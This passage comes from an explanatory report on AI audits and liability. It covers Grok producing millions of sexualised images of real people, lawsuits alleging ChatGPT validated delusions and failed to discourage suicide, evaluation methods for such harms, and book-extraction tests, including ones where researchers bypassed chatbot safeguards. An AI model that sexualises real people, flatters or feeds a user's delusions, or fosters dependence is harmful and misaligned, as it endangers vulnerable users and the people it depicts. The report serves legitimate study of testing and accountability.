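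This worry goes deeper than Desai's. Her remedies, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and reviewing audit quality, would make an auditor more trustworthy but wouldn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. An honest, qualified and well-paid auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would still have approved the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

Desai praises one change to the tests themselves, a combined audit now offered by the American Institute of CPAs and a company called AIUC. It joins an accountant's examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on New York's yearly ones, given how much some models' answers changed within weeks in Facchini's study.

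### Is fairness part of it?

California's laws cover fairness. SB 813 applies to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without listing them, and an announcement from Sen. McNerney's office, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, includes "inherent bias" among the harms that led to the bills. TechEquity, a campaign group, supported the register partly because audits could reduce bias. Discrimination is also illegal in California, so an audit of the controls an employer uses to avoid it would seem to count as a covered audit.

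But almost none of the proposals for compulsory audits cover fairness. Amodei wants outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Illinois bill deals with catastrophic risk, and the federal draft applies to frontier developers and their risk frameworks. A company could pass every audit in these proposals without anyone checking how its model treats job applicants. The main exception is California's AB 1018, which would require developers to get outside audits of systems that make important decisions about people. It had not passed by July 2026.

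Putting catastrophic risks first is defensible. A model that helped somebody release a dangerous virus could kill far more people than a biased ranking would, and a national evaluator with few staff should probably start with such risks. The two kinds of audit also require different expertise, so reassigning a biological weapons specialist from catastrophic risk to bias audits would do little to help a rejected applicant.

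Fairness could be neglected in both audit spending and standards. Auditors will train for the work that companies have to buy. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but the agency only has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". If no member of a working group studies discrimination, the group is unlikely to recommend a good metric for it. The agency could avoid this by creating a separate working group for decisions about jobs, credit and housing, where tests already exist and many of the people affected live in California.

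## Sexualised images of real people made with Grok

Disputes about fairness audits are often about what to measure. There is much less disagreement that a chatbot should refuse to undress a stranger in a photograph, and a tester can quickly check whether it refuses. Yet around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made an enormous number of sexualised images of real people. Outsiders noticed within days, but Grok kept making them.

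### What happened, and how researchers counted it

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies to posts. In late December 2025 it gained a feature that let users alter photographs of real people by describing the change they wanted, and it posted the results publicly. According to The Decoder, the flood of images began on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

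The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate estimate by the New York Times. Computer Weekly describes a third study, in which the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week before January 1.

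| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of adults and children | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | People in "minimal attire" | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children. It then scaled up:

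101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 images of children

Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter as much, as with the rare stereotypes in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. If CCDH had wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other pictures, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. Errors of that size would change the total for all sexualised images by a much smaller proportion.

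CCDH did not look at the original photographs or users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who were editing photographs of themselves. The three million estimate therefore counts sexualised pictures, and the number of victims or crimes is unknown.

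### Detecting the harm and stopping it

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 9. On January 14 it announced that the feature would no longer let anyone edit real people into revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. CCDH published its estimate of the scale of the harm a week later, so the estimate can't have prompted those changes.

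On January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH had found in its sample were still public. If the same share applied to all 23,300, about 6,700 would have been online that day.

The new limits also had gaps. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people after X restricted its own feature. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

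Several countries banned Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it keeps up to date. In October, The News International reported that Ofcom had found that some users could reach pornography without proving their age, and that X had since fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and had still not decided whether X broke the law.

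Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers pictures that users can share with each other on a service, but generally not pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. The Act could therefore cover an image on X but not the same image in the app. Pornography is an exception, but the duty there is to check users' ages. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since added measures on AI chatbots, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*.

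The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still open in early December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate.

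The failure was one of scope, because X left Grok out of its assessment. A few test requests before release would probably have exposed the problem. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms must also assess the services they have built into their own.

### How to measure refusals

The usual test measures how often a system declines requests it should decline:

refusal rate = requests refused / requests that it should refuse

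The tester writes a set of such requests in many wordings and sends each one several times, using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. The tester scores each attempt by whether the system produces a forbidden picture, since a chatbot may apologise and produce it anyway. The tester also needs harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a coat. Otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

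This criterion is clearer than fairness in depiction because an auditor doesn't first have to decide which population the pictures should represent. Treating groups equally is also no defence, so a generator that undressed men and women at the same rate would still fail.

A system that scores well on a test can still cause a lot of harm. If a tester sends 300 requests and the system refuses them all, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent (3/300, at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a million requests would produce 10,000 pictures. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

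The hard part is judging consent, because a picture cannot show it and a user can easily lie about it. A woman editing her own holiday photograph and a former partner who wants to humiliate her could produce identical pictures. The EU's new ban on such systems requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Sexualised images of children are illegal regardless of consent, but a grader still has to judge age from appearance.

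The practical answer is for Grok to refuse to sexualise images of any real person, which is roughly what X promised on January 14. This would stop some adults from editing pictures of themselves in this way, but that seems a minor loss. Refusing every such request also makes the system easier to test, because the tester no longer needs to know what the person in the photograph agreed to.

According to Faisal, the EU ban covers realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. Many of the bikini pictures that researchers counted may fall outside the ban, although they can still humiliate the people in them. A tester should therefore report images that break the law separately from images that break the company's own policy.

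### When the test itself is a crime

A tester can ask adult volunteers for permission, but no one can give permission for a sexual image of a child. In Britain it is a crime to possess one even if it is entirely artificial. An auditor who tested whether a model would make such an image could therefore be committing an offence if it did.

Two methods can partly substitute for testing the image generator directly. With the developer's help, an auditor can switch off the generator and test only the filter that reads requests. The developer can also compare its training data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Neither method shows what the generator would make if a request got past the filter. The UK government acknowledged in a policy paper that, without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail.

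A new offence could make some tests riskier still. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. An auditor who retrained an ordinary model to see whether its safeguards could be removed might end up making such a tool. The section has defences for people investigating crime, the security services and Ofcom, but no general one for independent auditors.

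In November 2025 the UK government proposed a separate defence for "authorised testers". Ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and removes child abuse images (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The IWF's reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

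The bill became law in 2026, but this did not authorise anyone to start testing, because the defence depends on ministers making regulations and authorising particular people under them. The offence in section 72 was also not in force when the Act received Royal Assent.

Limiting the defence to chosen testers is sensible, because a general exemption would give offenders an excuse. It also lets ministers decide who can check a model. A developer authorised to test its own product is still reporting on itself, so designating a charity would add more than designating another developer. The defence permits testing but does not require it, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes some campaigners as saying that the government needed to do more. The defence is also much narrower than the general protection that researchers want for testing AI systems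 without permission.

### What the law offers someone already harmed

Criminal law punishes the person who made or shared the picture. In Britain it was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to threaten to. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been illegal to create or request such an image without consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, including ones made with AI. A conviction may deter others and give the victim some sense of justice. But the police first have to identify the user, who may be anonymous or abroad, and a conviction doesn't by itself remove copies of the image.

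Removal duties help more directly. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act. The victim still has to find the picture and report it to each site. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably doesn't help with most bikini pictures. In Britain, Ofcom directs adults to the Revenge Porn Helpline and children to the Report Remove service. In September 2026 Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

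Critics of the US Take It Down Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, fear that platforms will remove too much. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, the safest policy is to delete whatever people report, which could include consensual adult material, news photographs or satire of politicians. US copyright law lets the person who posted something contest its removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims, but the Take It Down Act does neither. Critics also worry that encrypted messaging services will have to weaken their users' privacy to comply.

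These are good arguments for adding an appeal and a penalty for dishonest reports. They are weaker against the deadline, because a platform can restore a wrongly deleted picture, but an intimate image can spread widely in two days.

Platform and product regulation mainly protects future victims. The EU ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It applies to systems sold for making these images and to those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Faisal puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among suitable safeguards. Authorities will have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still be reasonable, and a refusal rate is the obvious evidence.

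A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites don't need an app store or a European office. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

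Victims can also sue and may win compensation, whereas a fine goes to the state. Plaintiffs in the United States accuse xAI of training Grok on child abuse images and leaving out standard safeguards. But suing is slow and expensive, and the courts have not yet settled how far an AI company is liable for pictures its users request.

In July 2026 Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, after the chatbot made sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, somebody will have to keep testing Grok to check that xAI is obeying the order.

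## Lawsuits over chatbots and users in crisis

A tester can usually see from one picture whether Grok has undressed somebody, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has harmed a person who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, because the harm may build up over hundreds of messages that each look kind. Since 2025, bereaved families and state governments have sued OpenAI in American courts over such harm. Most of what is publicly known about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' court papers, which OpenAI disputes.

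### The families' suits

One of the first cases concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue that the company could have cut off his conversations about self-harm, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and wrote a note for him.

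Seven more suits followed that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). In December, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

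In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company noted that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts and more context about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

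OpenAI's point about context is fair, since a few lines from a long conversation can mislead in either direction. Its argument about misuse is weaker, because people in crisis don't consult the terms of use. A month before its answer, OpenAI published its own estimates of how many users talk about suicide, but these came out after Adam's death, so they don't prove what the company foresaw at the time.

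A California court grouped twelve of the cases into one proceeding in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family claims that ChatGPT began acting like a philosophy tutor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it introduced dark ideas unprompted, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). If the family is right, a filter that looks for talk of suicide would have flagged little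 at the start.

The court still has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning it pays even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove that the company was careless. The families reply that OpenAI chose to favour emotional intimacy over safety, and that this choice is a design defect.

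In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He ruled on whether the suit could run alongside the California cases and made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

### The states' suits

In January 2026, Kentucky brought the first state suit over harm by a chatbot, against Character.AI, which lets users design their own chatbots (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable although it had encouraged vulnerable people to kill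 themselves and helped mass shooters. Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It claims that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, although OpenAI's minimum age is 13.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The main accusation is that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse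 OpenAI of using flattery and simulated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The company told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average doesn't rebut the accusation, because it can hide very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still only 14.7 minutes.

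A state that sues over deception generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew, so OpenAI's safety tests could become important evidence.

### What counts as a safe answer

"Do not harm a vulnerable user" is too vague to test, so researchers break it into questions about a chatbot's replies. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses a model to answer yes-or-no questions about replies to users with signs of psychosis. One question is whether the reply validates the user's delusion, for example by agreeing that they are under surveillance. Another is whether it labels the user as paranoid or tries to diagnose them. A good reply has to avoid both, so a model can't pass by telling every such user that they are ill.

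OpenAI asks for much the same thing in the guides for its models. In one example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says plainly that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges that the user is frightened, suggests ways to calm down, and gives the number of the US crisis line, 988.

OpenAI wrote these guides with help from clinicians to cover three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of each and how well an updated GPT-5 responds. The automated scores compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

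| Area | Share of weekly users with signs | Automated score, before and after the update | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The automated scores are the share of answers that OpenAI's grader found fully consistent with the company's guides, in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. Clinicians helped write and check the standard, but they didn't give these scores. OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the 92 percent score doesn't estimate performance in ordinary use.

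The clinicians rated more than 1,800 answers and found a clear improvement. But OpenAI gives only the relative fall in undesired answers. A 39 percent fall would leave a rate of about 30 percent if GPT-4o had given such answers half the time, and about 6 percent if it had given them a tenth of the time.

The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of answers. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time if half the answers were bad, so this rate is roughly midway between guessing and perfect agreement. Some disagreement is natural, because one psychiatrist may want a chatbot to contradict a delusion firmly while another worries that the user will stop listening. But because of this disagreement, a score of 92 percent depends heavily on whose idea of a good answer the grader applies.

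OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms also make the shares of users uncertain, as they did with the rare stereotypes in its study of names. If the detector wrongly flagged three users in every 10,000, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 0.07 percent.

### A rare failure among 900 million users

Small percentages can hide a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. Applying the October estimate for suicidal planning or intent gives:

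900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000 people a week

OpenAI hasn't published what share of them receive harmful answers from ChatGPT. If that share were 1 percent, 13,500 people would be affected every week, yet OpenAI could truthfully report that 99.9985 percent of its users had no such experience. Cutting the rate to 0.1 percent would still leave 1,350 people a week.

As with tests of Grok's refusals, even a perfect score can't rule out failures on this scale. After 1,000 safe answers in 1,000 test conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or roughly 4,000 people a week. A bad answer won't lead most of them to hurt themselves, and good answers may help many others. But with this many users, a company can have strong test results and still face dozens of lawsuits.

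### Tests of long conversations

A grader that sees only one message and one reply can't detect a chatbot gradually giving way to a user, so several research teams have one language model play a troubled user and talk to the chatbot under test. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), each of 16 scripted cases lasts 12 turns, and a grader scores whether the chatbot confirms the user's delusion, assists with something harmful or steps in to help. The danger is explicit in half the cases and implied in the rest. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 invented people in 16-turn conversations that start casually and can build up to serious distress with thoughts of self-harm. Some conversations include delusions and others don't, so the researchers can separate the effects of delusions from those of distress. They also test whether a standing safety instruction helps.

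In another test, from *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), simulated patients repeatedly ask a chatbot for the same reassurance in new words. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses simulated users based on real people's Reddit posts to test whether delusional language increases as the conversation goes on. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on reported cases of suicide, anorexia, addiction and other harms.

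Simulated users are inexpensive and put nobody at risk, but a model imitating a person in crisis may write more tidily than a real person would. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. Eighteen people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots gave the researchers their transcripts. The team picked out 589 passages, mostly of about 20 messages, in which the original chatbot had behaved worryingly. They gave each passage to newer models, one user message at a time, and had GPT-5.1 grade the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. The table shows results for some of the models in three of the five categories.

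| Source of the replies | Delusional | Sycophantic | Discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts, mostly GPT-4o | 86% | 62% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | About 21% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | About 21% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 10% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than OpenAI's older models. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, was the least sycophantic model tested but hardly ever discouraged users from harming themselves or others. The ideal score for discouraging harm may be below 100 percent, however, because the researchers counted every reply in a passage, and some replies may not have called for a warning.

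The rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

This may not contradict OpenAI's report in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations, because OpenAI's test appears to concern users who ask for instructions for self-harm. GPT-5.4 also almost never helped with harm in the tests by Moore and colleagues. A model can reliably refuse to give instructions and still often fail to discourage the person who asks, so auditors should report refusal and discouragement separately.

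The comparison with the original transcripts exaggerates progress, because the team chose passages in which the original chatbot had done badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, its rate of delusional replies was only 50 percent. The rate may also have dropped because the test left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, in which case the test may underestimate how badly the real product behaves. The grader's judgements matched human ones only 78 percent of the time. OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work, which reports substantial failures by both companies' models.

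OpenAI's newer work deals with warning signs spread over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses across several conversations by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the May updates brought improvements of 50 and 16 percent, respectively. Again, OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates.

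### Dependence and cause

Even the longest of these tests is short compared with real use. The transcripts Moore and colleagues used contain about 390,000 messages, while a simulated user typically stops after 12 or 16 turns. In the replay, the tested model's replies also never change the conversation, even though a better reply early on might have steered the user away from the decline and a worse one might have sped it up.

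Dependence is even harder to test, because every reply can be acceptable while the habit harms the user. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a night may get warm, sensible answers and still lose sleep, friends and a job. OpenAI looks for signs of dependence in messages, such as a user preferring the chatbot to people, but a message can't show what has happened to the rest of the user's life. Researchers would need to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who used chatbots less.

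Nor can a test of replies establish that a chatbot caused a death. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so a link between heavy use and suicide could run in either direction. Suppose that researchers solved this problem and found that, among 100,000 vulnerable people, ten would die by suicide in a year without chatbots and 15 with them. The share of the deaths that chatbots caused would be:

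(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

American civil courts ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, the answer would be no for each of the 15 deaths, even though chatbots caused five of them. Chatbots would have to more than double the risk of suicide to account for more than half of the deaths. Chatbots could also prevent more suicides than they cause, and the families of the people they harmed would still have a claim.

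A court can read the whole transcript, hear from relatives and doctors, and consider what else was going on in the person's life, so it doesn't have to rely on group figures. This makes it better placed than an auditor to decide what happened to one person, although its answer will often be uncertain too.

### What a court can do that an auditor can't

An auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to show. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, test results and records of who approved a release, and can question its staff under oath. It can also award damages to a family and order the company to change its product. The state suits could have wider effects than the families' suits, because an order against OpenAI could protect users who have not sued.

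Courts are slow, however. More than a year after the Raine family sued, the California judge was still dealing with basic legal questions. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last years and grow to 50 cases or more. By the time a jury reaches a verdict on GPT-4o, most users will have moved on to models that behave differently. Nine state courts will also consider many of the same questions in Florida's suit and the eight from October, and they may answer them differently.

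Judges can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former partner, who had recently left a mental health facility, had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. Within about a week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But the order covered only one account, and the woman first had to know about the danger and find a lawyer.

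An auditor can test a model before anyone uses it, repeat the test on each new version and estimate how often the model fails, which no court does routinely. Lawsuits also depend on someone finding the chats, and some families may never look for them. Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese police examined his devices.

### Whether a passed audit should be a defence

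Companies have a decent argument that an audit should count in their defense. A jury in one of these cases will read a terrible conversation and see none of the millions in which ChatGPT responded well. An audit provides that comparison. Companies also have less reason to test if one that pays for demanding tests and fixes the problems found still faces the same liability as one that tested nothing.

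Passing a test shouldn't give a company a full defence in these lawsuits. A model could pass a 12-turn test and then fail someone who has talked to it every night for months, and that person's family shouldn't lose their case because of a test that never covered such a conversation. A full defence would also reward companies for finding the easiest test. California's legislators dropped the legal protection they had planned for certified AI developers partly because of this danger.

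A passed audit should count as evidence but shouldn't decide the case. It deserves more weight if someone other than the company chose the tests, if the tests covered long conversations like the one in dispute, and if the auditor tested the version the person used, with its memory switched on. A passed audit matters most where the families have to prove negligence, because it bears directly on whether the company took care. Under strict liability, that question is mostly irrelevant, although test results could still help show whether a safer design was possible.

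Bad test results can help the person suing, which may discourage companies from testing, as may also happen under California's new law. Someone suing over a conversation with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 could cite its score of 27 percent, and OpenAI would have to explain that it had deliberately made the test hard. American rules of evidence already address a similar worry by generally preventing plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove a company's earlier negligence. Legislators could extend some of that protection to companies that publish a bad result and fix the problem promptly, but it shouldn't cover a company that finds the problem and releases the model anyway.

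## Writers, illustrators and translators: copied work and lost income

A developer may have copied a translator's translations to train a model, and her clients may then have switched to that model instead of hiring her. Unlike the families suing OpenAI, who can show a court a conversation when they ask for damages, she usually has nothing similar to show. Testers can find some evidence of the copying by prompting the model, but the lost work can only be seen in the labour market.

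### Testing whether a model has memorised a book

Language models memorise some of their training text, though they don't keep most of it word for word. Researchers detect memorised text by getting the model to reproduce it, a method called extraction. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated on file-sharing networks.

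The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens (about 75 words), gave the model the first half, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would produce all 50 tokens only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model's chance of producing it was at least 0.1 percent. They repeated the test every ten characters through the book to show how much of the text the model had memorised.

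To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same test on four books published after the models' training ended, and on a Microsoft model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books. Only copyright notices and famous quotations crossed the threshold.

Most models had memorised very little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book and, given only the opening words, reproduced nearly the whole novel. The researchers could extract less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, so an average would have hidden the difference between the two books.

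A model that scores low on an extraction test may still have memorized much of a book. Longer prompts raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

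| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. Developers have since replaced these models.

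Similar tests exist for pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and found about 100 near-copies. An illustrator may worry more about a generator that imitates her style. Such a test doesn't detect that kind of imitation, and copyright generally doesn't protect style.

### A test that counted too much

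Some extraction tests are much less careful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counted matches as short as five words, when the field normally requires about 37. The researchers also gave the models detailed summaries of each excerpt, so a model could match a phrase by rearranging words from the prompt. They made 100 attempts per excerpt and pooled the matches.

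The study did not include a test on books the models had never seen, so nobody knows how many matches were coincidences. In one comparison, a model given extra training on synthetic stories instead of real books still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The study treated such results as close to zero, although a similar score in the main experiment would have counted as memorising about a fifth of the book.

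Cooper helped write both of the other studies and so has a stake in which method people trust. But anyone can check the five-word limit. The limit also matters outside academia, because people considering lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the study in court.

### What the courts have decided

Even a sound extraction test can't show whether the training was lawful. A developer could download a million pirated books and train a model that reproduces none of them. In the United States, whether training is lawful usually depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. Cooper and colleagues say their results are relevant to whether a model contains a copy and whether its output infringes copyright, but not to whether training is fair use.

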